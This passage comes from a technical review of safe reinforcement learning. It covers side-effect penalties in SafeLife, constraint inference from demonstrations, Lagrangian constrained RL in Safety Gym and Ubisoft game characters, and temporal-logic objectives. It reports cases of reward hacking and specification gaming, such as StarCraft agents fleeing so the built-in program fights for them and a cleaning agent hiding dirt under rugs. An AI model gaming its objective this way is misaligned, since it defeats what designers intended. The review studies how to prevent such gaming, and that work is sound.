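Another exploit appeared in early experiments that gave no points for damage. The reward was rising, and the researchers thought training was going as planned. When they looked at the battles, they saw the units running out of the area where the learned agents controlled them. StarCraft's built-in program then took over the units and fought fairly well, as Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues.

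The designers wanted victory and rewarded exactly that, and the team did win more often. The missing constraint was that the agents had to do the fighting themselves. The designers added it by changing the boundary so that the built-in program could no longer intervene.

A penalty for leaving the area would have been less reliable. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a team that raises its chance of winning from 10% to 90% by leaving gains 1.6 points on average. Any smaller penalty would have left the exploit worthwhile, and the penalty needed would have depended on how well the built-in program fights in each scenario.

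Samvelyan and colleagues describe a related precaution. StarCraft units normally return fire without an order, so an agent could earn points for damage it had not chosen to inflict. The designers replaced the agents' units with copies that never attack on their own and left the enemy's units unchanged. They wanted to encourage the agents to discover tactics themselves.

With these changes, the agents had to fight, and their results varied widely. QMIX, the strongest algorithm in the original tests, won at least 97% of its battles in five scenarios but no more than 3% in three others. If the built-in program could still have taken over, these figures would partly have measured the program's skill.

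In both games, the designers discovered the missing rule because the agents broke it. Researchers have tried to avoid this by penalising side effects of every kind or by inferring constraints from what people do.

### Measuring side effects after the agent stops

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built a game in which the reward does not depend on how carefully the agent works. The test levels are 26-by-26 grids that wrap around at the edges and follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The agent walks around adding and removing cells. It earns 3 points for each living cell it adds to a blue goal square, 1 point for each red cell it removes and 1 point for reaching the exit. Green cells are worth no points, but they form fragile patterns that a careless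 agent destroys.

A penalty for disturbing green cells would easily teach the agent to avoid them, but Wainwright and Eckersley regard this as cheating. Designers usually can't list every possible side effect, so SafeLife tests whether an agent can avoid damage that nobody has told it about.

To measure the damage, the tester compares the level with what would have happened without the agent:

1. The agent plays until the episode ends, at step t.
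2. The tester runs the level for another 1,000 steps without the agent and records every state.
3. The tester restarts the level, runs it for t steps without the agent and records the next 1,000 states.
4. For each type of cell, the tester calculates how often it occupied each square in the two recordings, then measures the difference between the two maps.

The measure of difference is the earth-mover distance, the least work needed to turn one map into the other. Moving a cell by d squares counts as tanh(d/5) units of work, which is about 0.20 for one square, 0.76 for five and almost 1 for a long move. Adding or removing a cell counts as 1 unit.

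The extra 1,000 steps matter because damage can spread after the agent has gone. Three living cells in a row form a pattern that flips between horizontal and vertical forever. If the agent removes one of the outer cells, each of the other two has only one living neighbour, so both die on the next step. Comparing at the moment of removal would show one missing cell, while comparing later shows all three. The hopping robot's dive also called for extra steps, because the robot fell after the time limit.

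Averaging over many states also reduces the effect of randomness. Some levels contain spawners, which keep creating new cells at random, so two runs differ even if the agent does nothing. With 1,000 states, this noise comes to about 10% of the number of randomly changing cells. If the agent walks through a chaotic yellow pattern that soon regrows, the averages hardly change, so the measure treats the disturbance as harmless.

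### Agents that stop working or destroy spawners

Wainwright and Eckersley use this measure only for testing, because an agent that trained on it might learn only to do well on the test. For training, they tried a simpler penalty of λ points for each cell that differs from its state at the start of the level. The table gives average results over 100 test levels per task. A side-effect score of 0 means no damage, although random patterns produce a score of about 0.1 even if the agent leaves them alone.

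| Task | Penalty λ | Share of task completed | Side effects on green patterns | Side effects on yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 0 | 48% | 0.35 | none present |
| | 1 | 42% | 0.21 | none present |
| | 2 | 27% | 0.13 | none present |
| Remove patterns | 0 | 76% | 0.27 | none present |
| | 1 | 70% | 0.19 | none present |
| | 2 | 53% | 0.10 | none present |
| Remove patterns, with spawners | 0 | 76% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
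| | 0.5 | 70% | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| | 1 | 29% | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| | 1.5 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.11 |

In levels without spawners, the penalty reduced the damage, but the agents also did less of their task. In levels with spawners, the penalty caused damage because every new cell counted as a departure from the starting state, so the agent learned to destroy the new growth. Side effects on yellow patterns rose from 0.09 to 0.91. At the highest penalty, the agent did almost nothing and so caused hardly any damage.

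In another set of levels, the agent only had to find the exit. A penalty of 0.1 reduced its success rate from 64% to 7% without making it safer.

Someone has to decide how much damage a completed task is worth. Weights & Biases' *SafeLife Benchmark Experiments* reports later runs that use a combined score:

score = 75 · reward + 25 · (1 − length/1000) − 200 · side effects

Here, reward and side effects are proportions between 0 and 1, and length is the number of steps. An agent that does nothing until the limit of 1,000 steps scores 0. Applying the formula to Wainwright and Eckersley's averages gives the agent that removes patterns a score of about 26 without a penalty, 36 with λ = 1 and 31 with λ = 2. The agent that builds patterns scores −21, −5 and −5, so by this standard it did worse than an agent that does nothing.

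The main objection to a general penalty is that it still depends on what the designer counts as "no effect". Measuring change from the starting state penalizes the agent for natural changes. Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted can encourage it to undo the good it has done. The designer could instead compare each action with doing nothing from that moment on, but Wainwright and Eckersley point out that a driving agent might then stop steering.

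One reply is to penalise changes in what the agent could still achieve, rather than changes in the world. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) tests this idea in SafeLife with an agent that pursues the usual reward while preserving its ability to earn a second, unrelated reward. The hope is that an agent that preserves this ability will also leave most of its surroundings intact. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) keeps SafeLife's own penalty but uses it to train a separate safety agent, which is meant to work across different tasks.

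Neither method would have helped much with the StarCraft exploit, because units that leave the battlefield disturb less than units that fight. A penalty on side effects might even have encouraged units to leave. In hide-and-seek, such a penalty would have applied to the hiders' forts, since they were side effects.

### Inferring a forbidden bridge

A person who passes up an easy reward may know of a constraint that the simulator lacks. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with two bridges in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The lower bridge is on the shortest route to a goal, but in the real world a lion is sitting on it, which the simulator leaves out. An agent that sees an expert take the upper bridge can conclude that something is wrong with the lower one.

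Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a calculation. They assume that the reward is known and that people usually, but not always, choose routes with a high return. The probability of a trace is then

P(trace) = exp(β · R) / Z

where R is its return, β measures how consistently people choose the best route, and Z is the sum of exp(β · R) over all permitted traces. A new constraint removes traces from Z, which makes the remaining ones more probable. The method looks for the constraint that removes the most probability without ruling out anything that people actually did.

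Suppose the lower route takes 8 moves and the upper one 10, each move costs 1 point, and β = 1. Without any constraint, a person would take the upper bridge with probability e⁻¹⁰ / (e⁻⁸ + e⁻¹⁰), or about 12%. One such crossing could easily be chance, but the probability that three people would all take the upper bridge is only 0.17%. If the lower bridge is off limits, that probability rises to 1, about 590 times as high. Forbidding a cell that neither route touches would not change this probability, so the method selects the lower bridge as the constraint.

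A trivial solution to the calculation is to forbid everything that nobody did. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time and stopping when the next one would barely improve the fit. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a version that explicitly penalizes larger sets of constraints.

Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. The method inferred that there was an obstacle in the middle of the room, but it marked only some of the cells the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others. In a simulated grid, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal lay to the right and an agent would rarely have made that move anyway.

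The original method needs a list of all states and a model of how actions change them. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network that learns which actions to forbid, so their version also works for simulated robots. They tested it in a small environment similar to CoastRunners, in which an agent drives around a track and earns 3 points for each golden tile it enters. Without constraints, the agent stepped back and forth on one tile. After learning constraints from an expert who drove around the track, it did as well as the expert. In 2016, OpenAI had proposed using demonstrations for this kind of problem.

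Learned constraints can also transfer to other agents. Anwar and colleagues taught a four-legged robot to stay out of a forbidden area, then gave the same constraints to a robot with two disabled legs and to a simple moving point. Both did as well as an expert. Two comparison methods also prevented every violation, but they forbade so much that their agents got less reward than agents that ignored the constraints. Counting violations alone would not have shown that these methods were too restrictive.

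A serious objection is that the method treats everything people leave undone alike, whether the reason is caution, habit or ignorance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move on the fifth line of the board that players had learned to use only on the third or fourth. Constraints inferred from human games could have ruled it out. Scobee and Sastry found that more demonstrations reduce the number of false constraints, but this only helps with constraints inferred from coincidences, not with those inferred from habits everyone shares. Failing to distinguish these reasons can be useful for preventing exploits. Few people would think of riding a box across the room, and an agent that inferred a ban from this would play more like a person.

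The demonstrations also have to be free of violations. Scobee and Sastry's method never selects a constraint that even one demonstration violates, so one careless demonstrator can prevent it from inferring a rule that everyone else follows.

### Reading constraints from an untrodden carpet

An agent may be able to learn what people avoid without seeing them do anything. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the idea that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a robot that can reach its goal along a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people have probably been avoiding it, and the robot should too. If people chose between the two routes at random, the carpet would still be untouched after ten trips only about once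 in a thousand times.

The agent has to consider every past that could have led to the present state and weigh how likely each one is under different preferences. This is feasible in a small grid, but larger environments have too many possible pasts to consider. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) uses neural networks that learn to work backwards from a state to the actions that probably produced it. In simulated robots, the algorithm reproduced a skill from a single state of a robot that had mastered it.

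That reduces the computational difficulty, but the method still needs a world where someone has already acted on the relevant preferences. Random generators build the rooms in hide-and-seek and the levels in SafeLife, so their starting states contain no information about what people avoid.

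## Video-game characters trained under separate constraints

A designer who knows which behaviour to prevent still has to decide how heavily to penalise it. The games company Ubisoft describes a character that learned to cross a complicated map but jumped for no reason and kept swinging its view from side to side. Another character, trained for the fighting game For Honor, learned to exploit a weakness in the game's built-in fighter by running away and then ambushing it. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) tried writing behavioural requirements as separate constraints, each with its own limit, instead of as terms of one reward.

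### Penalties chosen by hand

Roy and colleagues' smaller test environment is the Arena, where a character has to reach a green tile. The character earns 1 point for arriving and small amounts for getting closer. They began with the usual method, which subtracts a fixed weight from the reward each time the character breaks a requirement. They tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained a new agent for every combination.

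| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met the requirements and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Look at a marker 90% of the time | 7 | many |
| The same, and stay out of lava 99% of the time | 49 | 2 |
| The same, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time | 343 | 0 |

Looking at the marker hardly interferes with walking, so every weight was enough to meet that requirement. Lava is often in the way, and the character wades through it if its weight is too low and neglects the goal if the weight is too high. The largest search used about a billion steps of simulation and found no suitable weights. However, seven values per weight is a coarse grid, and Roy and colleagues concede that expert knowledge or a better search would help somewhat.

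### A penalty that adjusts itself

A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions to an ordinary decision process, each with a limit. The aim is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_Cₖ(π) ≤ dₖ for every constraint k

where J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_Cₖ(π) is its expected total of cost k, and dₖ is the limit. The Lagrangian method turns this into ordinary reinforcement learning. At each step the agent receives the reward minus λₖ times each cost, where λₖ is a multiplier that changes during training:

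λₖ ← max(0, λₖ + η · (J_Cₖ − dₖ))

The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls once the agent is below the limit, though never below zero. The step size η sets how fast the penalty changes.

The robot in the varnished room shows how this works. Its short route has a return of 42 and leaves three marks, its detour has a return of 38 and leaves none, and the limit is an average of two marks. Let λ start at 1 and η be 0.5. The short route is worth 42 − 3 = 39, so the robot takes it and leaves one mark too many. The multiplier rises to

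1 + 0.5 · (3 − 2) = 1.5

and the short route is now worth only 37.5. The robot switches to the detour, which is two marks under the limit, so λ drops to 1.5 + 0.5 · (0 − 2) = 0.5 and the robot returns to the varnish. One more crossing brings λ back to 1, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle has two short crossings and one detour, for an average of exactly two marks.

With a smaller step size, λ would hover around 4/3, where both routes are worth 38. The best policy under the constraint takes the short route with probability 2/3, for an average return of 40.7. No fixed penalty reliably produces this mixture, because the robot always drives through the varnish when the penalty is below 4/3 and never does when it is above. Roy and colleagues point out that a constrained problem may need a policy that chooses at random, whereas an ordinary decision process always has an optimal deterministic policy.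 The mixed policy also leaves three marks in two episodes out of three, so it would not satisfy a designer who wanted at most two marks in every episode.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the method with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Normally the designer sets the fine and finds out later how often the car crashes. Under a constraint, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets that rate. Unlike a shield, the method doesn't block unsafe actions, so the car collides often while the fine is still too low.

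### Five constraints at once

Roy and colleagues use only costs of 0 or 1, which record whether an event happened at a given step. The limit is then simply the share of steps on which the event may happen. (In earlier work, researchers had to train an unconstrained agent first to find out what a sensible limit would be.) They set these limits for the Arena and for OpenWorld, a much larger map with buildings, tunnels and 50 pads that throw the character into the air:

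| Event | Limit in the Arena | Limit in OpenWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Not looking at the marker | 10% | 10% |
| Not touching the ground | 40% | 40% |
| Standing in lava | 1% | 0.1% |
| Energy below the minimum | 1% | 1% |
| Moving above the speed limit | 1% | no constraint |

The marker rule is a cost for looking away. A bonus for looking could have encouraged the character to put off reaching the goal.

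When trained without constraints, the character quickly learned to reach the goal but broke every limit. With any one of the five constraints, it learned to reach the goal and comply. With all five, it complied but never learned to reach the goal, like the robot that obeys every rule by staying in its corner. Roy and colleagues think the character settles on a harmless routine and cannot improve on it without breaking some constraint along the way.

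Adding success as another constraint solved this. The character had to reach the goal in at least 99% of episodes, and it then met all five limits and did the task. It learned even faster when the multiplier for the success constraint also scaled up the ordinary reward, which includes small rewards for getting closer to the goal.

A constraint that the agent can't satisfy causes a different problem. For 7.5 million steps, Roy and colleagues required a character never to touch the ground, then replaced this with a feasible rule. By then, the constraint's multiplier had grown so large that learning collapsed. They therefore rescale the multipliers so that the multipliers and the main reward's weight always add up to 1.

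In OpenWorld, the character met its four limits and reached its goals after up to 50 million steps of training. Ubisoft writes that the Lagrangian method's settings needed no changes for the larger map, but the preprint lists a learning rate for the multipliers 600 times lower than in the Arena.

The constrained agents handled five requirements, while the search over fixed weights failed with three. But the constrained agents trained for 10 million steps in the Arena instead of 3 million, and they needed the success constraint. Without it, they did no better than an agent trained on a badly weighted reward.

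The limits also allow odd behaviour. The rule against leaving the ground limits time in the air, not the number of jumps, so a character may hop all the way to its goal if it spends 60% of the time on the ground. It may also swing its view from side to side, provided the marker stays in sight often enough.

### What a limit of 25 allows

Most work on constrained reinforcement learning limits the total cost of an episode instead of the share of steps that violate a constraint. The permitted rate of violations therefore depends on the episode length. A limit of 25 violating steps allows violations on 2.5% of steps in a 1,000-step episode and 25% in a 100-step episode. If episodes last 25 steps or fewer, the agent can't break the limit.

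An agent may even lower its cost per episode by shortening its own episodes. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) trained a hopping robot to stay below a certain speed. Early in training, one algorithm had a lower cost per episode than another, largely because its episodes ended sooner. When they measured the longest unbroken run of violations as a share of the episode, the algorithm with the lower cost was the more dangerous of the two.

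A limit on the share of steps avoids this problem but lets an agent lower its share of violations by prolonging the episode. A character that spends two steps of a 40-step episode in lava has a share of 5%. If it waited on safe ground for another 160 steps before finishing, its share would fall to 1%, within the Arena's limit, even though it spent the same two steps in lava. The time limit restricts how many steps it can add.

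Both kinds of limit usually apply to an average. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) points out that an average reveals little about the worst episodes. With a limit of 25 and 1,000-step episodes, an agent could violate the rule on every step of one episode in forty and still meet the limit.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares a limit on average damage with a limit that must hold in every episode. At each step, the agent can stop or take an action that earns 1 point and causes 1 unit of damage. If damage may average up to 5 units per episode, the best policy takes the action with probability 5/6 at each step. If damage may never exceed 5 units, the best policy takes the action five times and stops. Both policies earn 5 points on average, but the first exceeds 5 units of damage in about a third of its episodes.

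To respect a strict limit, an agent has to know how much of its budget is left. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) makes this point about games that end when the player's energy runs out, where the constraint applies within each game rather than to an average or total over many games. Roy and colleagues' character observes the remaining time and how often it has broken each rule so far, although its limits apply only on average.

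Discounting loosens a limit further. Suppose a designer discounts costs with γ = 0.99 and keeps the limit of 25 for a 1,000-step episode. An agent that follows the rule for the first 138 steps can then violate it on all of the remaining 862, because the discounted costs of those violations add up to just under 25.

A designer can correct for this, but the price depends on the episode length. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a limit δ on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state in steps 0 to T. Without discounting, it is enough to allow a risk of δ/(T + 1) per step. With discounting, the paper reduces this allowance to

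δ · γᵀ(1 − γ) / (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)

so that even a violation on the last step counts enough. With γ = 0.99, the allowance shrinks by a factor of 1.7 for 100 steps and by a factor of about 2,300 for 1,000 steps. At that point it would be simpler not to discount the cost.

### The choices in Safety Gym

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated rooms in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes. The rooms contain forbidden areas, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects, and the layout changes at random in every episode.

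The environments report costs but leave the limit to the user. For their own experiments, Ray and colleagues combined all the safety rules into a single cost of 0 or 1 per step. Brushing against a vase therefore adds the same cost as hitting a moving object, and doing both at once adds no more than doing either. They made every episode 1,000 steps long, did not discount the costs, and set the limit at 25. The limit is therefore 2.5% of steps for every robot, and no robot can lower its total cost by ending its episode early.

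These choices make results comparable, but the limit still applies to an average. Some later researchers have used a limit of zero, as in *SB-TRPO* (2025), which tests algorithms on Safety Gym's successor. Since costs can't be negative, an average of zero rules out even occasional bad episodes, and the permitted rate no longer depends on episode length.

In the original tests, reducing unsafe behavior also reduced return. Across 18 environments, PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier removed about 97% of the cost above the limit but achieved only 24% of the return of ordinary PPO. With a four-legged robot, it achieved almost no return. Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm that calculates a new penalty at every update, achieved 78% of ordinary PPO's return but left 59% of the excess cost.

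### Constraints in plain English

Writing a cost function takes programming skill, which the owner of a household robot may not have. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, built HazardWorld to test whether agents can follow constraints written in ordinary English. It has a grid version and a robot version based on Safety Gym, and its constraints are of three kinds:

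- A budget, such as walking on lava no more than five times.
- A distance, such as staying more than two steps away from water.
- A sequence, such as not walking on water after walking on grass.

Yang and colleagues showed online workers a picture of the environment and the details of a rule, and asked them to describe the rule in words. The workers wrote 984 descriptions for the grid and 2,381 for the robot.

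Yang and colleagues' agent has two parts. An interpreter reads the text and the agent's surroundings, marks the forbidden cells and estimates the budget of allowed violations. For constraints that depend on the order of events, it also keeps a memory of where the agent has been. A separate policy then chooses actions using the marked cells, the budget and a running count of violations. Yang and colleagues train the interpreter first, on random walks labelled with the true costs, because the policy could learn from wrong labels if both parts were trained together.

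The grid tests used new wordings, new maps and a new reward, under which a key that had earned the agent 3 points now lost it 3. Yang and colleagues report up to 11 times the reward of other approaches and up to 1.8 times fewer violations, though they consider the benchmark far from solved. Because the interpreter doesn't depend on the task, they could combine several constraints by adding up the marked cells, without retraining.

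Budgets still cause problems when they are written in plain language. One worker wrote that special shoes allow walking on lava "only up to 5 times", which could mean five steps or five crossings. HazardWorld counts steps. Its formal constraint is a discounted average, which is probably not what a person means by "up to 5 times". Each text describes a rule that the designers had already programmed, so the tests don't show what an agent would do with a rule the designers had not thought of.

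### Dirt under a rug

A constraint can also target reward hacking directly. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a room of 25 cells with four patches of dirt and a bin. The agent can vacuum up one patch at a time and carry it to the bin, or it can cover a patch with a rug. Its reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, so covering a patch earns as much as cleaning it. An agent trained on this reward covered two patches and delivered none to the bin.

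Osei then added a cost of 1 for each patch covered, and another 1 if the agent was still carrying dirt at step 40, when the episode ended. In this room, the costs account exactly for the difference between apparent and real cleaning:

patches that no longer look dirty = patches delivered + total cost

If an agent could never exceed a cost of K, it would deliver at least the number of patches the sensor counts, minus K. This guarantee holds for every episode, not just on average, but an agent that does nothing also satisfies it.

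The experiment itself had no such limit. Osei used a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost, so the method was closer to a hand-weighted reward than to Roy and colleagues' rising multipliers. (*IR³* (2026) proposes rising multipliers for language models, with a ceiling on the part of the reward that comes from hacking.) The new agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches.

The penalty was only partly responsible for the agent's improvement. Half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, and in an earlier version, where new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, the agent drifted back towards its old results. Osei also writes that the final agent abandoned no dirt, but the reported total cost is 1. Since the agent covered nothing, it must have been holding a patch of dirt when time ran out. It could not have anticipated this, because its observations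 include the room, its position and whether it is carrying dirt, but not the time.

### When the constraint itself is wrong

Ray and colleagues discuss the main objection to all these methods, which is that someone still has to write the cost functions. A mistake there can make an agent unsafe just as a mistake in the reward can, so constraints might only move the problem from the reward to the cost functions.

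Ray and colleagues reply that people can teach an agent costs through feedback or demonstrations, as they can with rewards. They also expect prohibitions to carry over between tasks better than goals do. A rule against hitting people applies whichever product an agent is assembling, whereas a reward for assembling one product is of little use for another. They offered this as a conjecture, and HazardWorld later provided some support for it, because the same interpreter still worked after the reward changed.

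A limit is also easier to check than a weight. If a designer allows lava on 1% of steps and the character stands in it on 4%, it has clearly broken the limit. A weight of 2 can't be checked this way, because the right weight depends on everything else in the reward. This seems to me the better argument for constraints, but it only applies to behaviour that someone has thought to measure. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly points out that the guarantees of training limits in general depend on the quantity they control.

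Osei could write a penalty for rugs because the rugs were there by design. Ubisoft's developers would have had to see their fighter run away before they could limit retreating, and then decide how much was reasonable. A general penalty on side effects doesn't require developers to identify each unwanted behavior, but in SafeLife it also stopped agents from doing their tasks. Even in Safety Gym, one of the easier rooms contains a vase that the robot can hit without penalty, so an agent with a perfect safety record there may have knocked it over in every episode.

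## Rules that must hold forever

A limit of 25 violations is meaningful only if the episode has a known length, but many safety rules have no time limit. A designer who writes "never touch a car" usually wants the rule to hold forever, not just for the first 1,000 steps. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such rules. Computer scientists developed it in the 1970s to specify how programs should behave, and some researchers now give an agent an LTL formula to satisfy instead of a reward to maximize.

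### Always, eventually and until

LTL takes simple statements about a single state, such as "a car is touching the player", and adds operators that refer to time. In the following example, the player of a game has to cross a busy road, pick up a key and leave through an exit. The sign ¬ means "not".

| Operator | Formula | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always (G) | G ¬hit | No car ever hits the player |
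| Eventually (F) | F exit | The player reaches the exit at some point |
| Until (U) | ¬exit U key | The player does not use the exit until they have the key |

A trace satisfies G a if a is true at every step, and F a if a is true at one step or more. It satisfies a U b if b is true at some step and a is true at every step before that.

The "until" rule is stricter than it sounds in English, because the player has to pick up the key eventually, and a player who stands on the pavement forever violates it. The robot in the varnished room could satisfy its bell rule by staying in a corner, so that rule needs a weaker operator, which also allows *a* to stay true forever even if *b* never becomes true.

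Operators can be nested. F G upright requires a pendulum to swing up eventually and then stay up, and G F gate requires a guard to keep returning to a gate, however long the game lasts.

### An episode that stops too early

Standard LTL is defined on traces that never end. Suppose a time limit stops the road game after 200 steps, while the player is unhurt but still on the road. A car might have hit the player at step 201, and the player might have reached the exit at step 230, so neither G ¬hit nor F exit has a settled truth value.

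Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024), in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, study a three-valued version of the logic for finite traces. A formula is true if every endless continuation of the trace satisfies it, false if none does, and "?" otherwise. During an unfinished episode, "always avoid cars" can therefore be false or "?" but never true, while "eventually reach the exit" can be true or "?" but never false. The definition counts every continuation that can be written down, including ones the game doesn't allow, whereas the safe-continuation rule for the hopping robot depends on what the simulator can do.

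A test program often has to return yes or no. Eisner, Fisman and colleagues, in *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths* (2003), describe three conventions for settling the doubtful cases, which they developed for testing hardware. For the player who is still on the road, they give these results:

| Convention | Always avoid cars | Eventually reach the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: true if in doubt | true | true |
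| Neutral: true if the trace so far satisfies it | true | false |
| Strong: false if in doubt | false | false |

Eisner and colleagues consider the weak convention useful for a monitor that runs alongside a test of arbitrary length, and the strong convention useful for a test meant to continue until it can confirm the result. Under the strong convention, no finite episode can pass "always avoid cars".

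The neutral convention is the basis of LTLf, the usual version of the logic for finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), define "always" as "until the last step" and "eventually" as "by the last step". They also point out that nesting these operators on a finite trace makes both G F gate and F G gate mean only that the guard is at the gate on the last step. In a 100-step trace, a guard who is at the gate only on the last step satisfies both formulas, while one who visits every ten steps but is away on the last step satisfies neither. A conditional rule such as "whenever the alarm sounds, the guard later goes to the gate" keeps more of its meaning, although an alarm on the last step violates it unless the guard is already there.

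Amjad and colleagues distinguish completed traces from partial ones, which is close to the distinction between termination and truncation. If the player dies on the road, the trace is complete, and "eventually reach the exit" is false. If the time limit stops the game, the trace is partial. Applying LTLf to both kinds of episode is much the same mistake as treating a time limit as a termination during training.

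A tester can avoid the mistake by recording both whether a rule is satisfied or violated and whether that could still change. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) uses the four resulting verdicts to monitor running business processes. At step 200 of the road game, the player has temporarily satisfied "always avoid cars" and temporarily violated "eventually reach the exit". A collision would permanently violate the first rule, and reaching the exit would permanently satisfy the second.

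### Which rules an agent can learn reliably

The missing future also limits what anyone can promise about training. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, worked out which LTL rules an agent can learn with a guarantee. Their criterion is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The user chooses an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. The algorithm observes N transitions in an unknown environment and then produces a policy π, which must satisfy

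P( V(π) ≥ V(best) − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

where V is the probability that a policy's trace satisfies the rule. The algorithm has to achieve this in every environment, and N may depend only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, growing no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and those two numbers.

The theorem is that such an algorithm exists for a rule if and only if the rule is finitary, meaning that its truth value is always settled within a fixed number of steps H. "Avoid cars for the next 100 steps" is finitary, but none of the three rules for the road game is.

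The proof uses pairs of environments that are hard to tell apart. In game terms, the simplest pair is two rooms with two buttons each. In the first room, the left button opens the exit with probability p, and the right button opens a trapdoor with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. In the second room, the buttons are swapped. The rule is "eventually reach the exit". An agent that always presses the correct button satisfies the rule with probability 1, however small p is, and an agent that always presses the wrong one never does.

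An agent that has seen neither the exit nor the trapdoor open has no information about which room it is in. Whatever policy it chooses, its probabilities of success in the two rooms add up to 1, so for any ε below 0.5 the policy can be good enough in only one of them. The chance that N presses reveal nothing is (1 − p)ᴺ, and in that case the algorithm fails at least half the time in one of the rooms. Keeping the failure probability down to δ therefore requires

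½ · (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, or N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.1, the algorithm needs at least 16 presses if p is 0.1, 161 if p is 0.01, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The designer doesn't know p, and for any fixed N, the algorithm needs more than N presses if p is small enough. The rule "never fall through the trapdoor" has the same problem in the same rooms.

Yang and colleagues show that every other non-finitary rule has a loop that no finite number of repetitions can settle as satisfying or violating the rule. For example, driving safely round a block forever satisfies "always avoid cars", but a crash after any number of laps would violate it. They build a pair of environments around the loop. In both, the agent leaves the loop with a small probability p, and its choice of action determines whether the rule ends up satisfied.

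In the other direction, they add a small automaton to the environment that keeps track of a finitary rule, and give a reward of 1 when the agent satisfies it. An existing algorithm for episodes of fixed length then provides the guarantee. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples it needs is at most

|S||A|H³/ε² + |S|²|A|H⁴/ε

where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states, including those of the automaton. Doubling H raises this bound by a factor of 8 to 16, even if the automaton stays the same size.

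### Fifteen algorithms in the two rooms

Yang and colleagues also tested 15 algorithms, each pairing one of five ways of turning an LTL formula into a reward with one of three standard learning methods. In the two-button environment, they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001 in five steps and gave the algorithms between 10 and 100,000 samples. For each setting, they estimated how often an algorithm produced a policy within 0.1 of the best.

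At every value of p, this share rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples increased, but smaller values of p required more samples. Yang and colleagues describe the growth in required samples as exponential. The theoretical bound is proportional to 1/p, and since each step divided p by about 3.2, a requirement that followed the bound would also look exponential from one step to the next. They found the same pattern in a grid with traps, where each move succeeded between 10% and 40% of the time.

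The theorem means that nobody can tell from the size of an environment how much training is enough. Agents can still learn to avoid cars, since the algorithms eventually learned the rule. A tester can also still use a labelling function to detect a collision as soon as it happens.

A simulator that can save and restore its state doesn't remove the obstacle, because the proof holds even if the algorithm can sample any action in any state. Knowing the probabilities does help. Atari games without sticky actions are deterministic, so trying each action once in each state would reveal them all. But the console's 128 bytes of memory can take 2¹⁰²⁴ different values, so a guarantee that depends on trying every state has no practical use.

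### Ways round the theorem

Yang and colleagues sort the alternatives into four groups, according to which requirement they relax.

The most direct way to deal with rules that must hold forever is to use only finitary rules, which can be decided within a fixed number of steps. Plain linear temporal logic (LTL) is clumsy for writing these, because "a holds for 100 steps" needs a formula with 100 terms, so researchers have designed languages that state the number of steps directly.

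Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm with a weaker guarantee. It trains for as long as the user allows and then reports the ε it has achieved. The reported value is accurate, but it may be 1, which holds for any policy.

A third option is to assume more about the environment. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) gives an algorithm for all LTL rules, but the user must supply a "recurrence time" T. T is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the agent has entered a set of states it can never leave and has visited each of them twice. Its behaviour up to that point shows what it will do forever. In the two-button room with p = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, T is about 230 steps.

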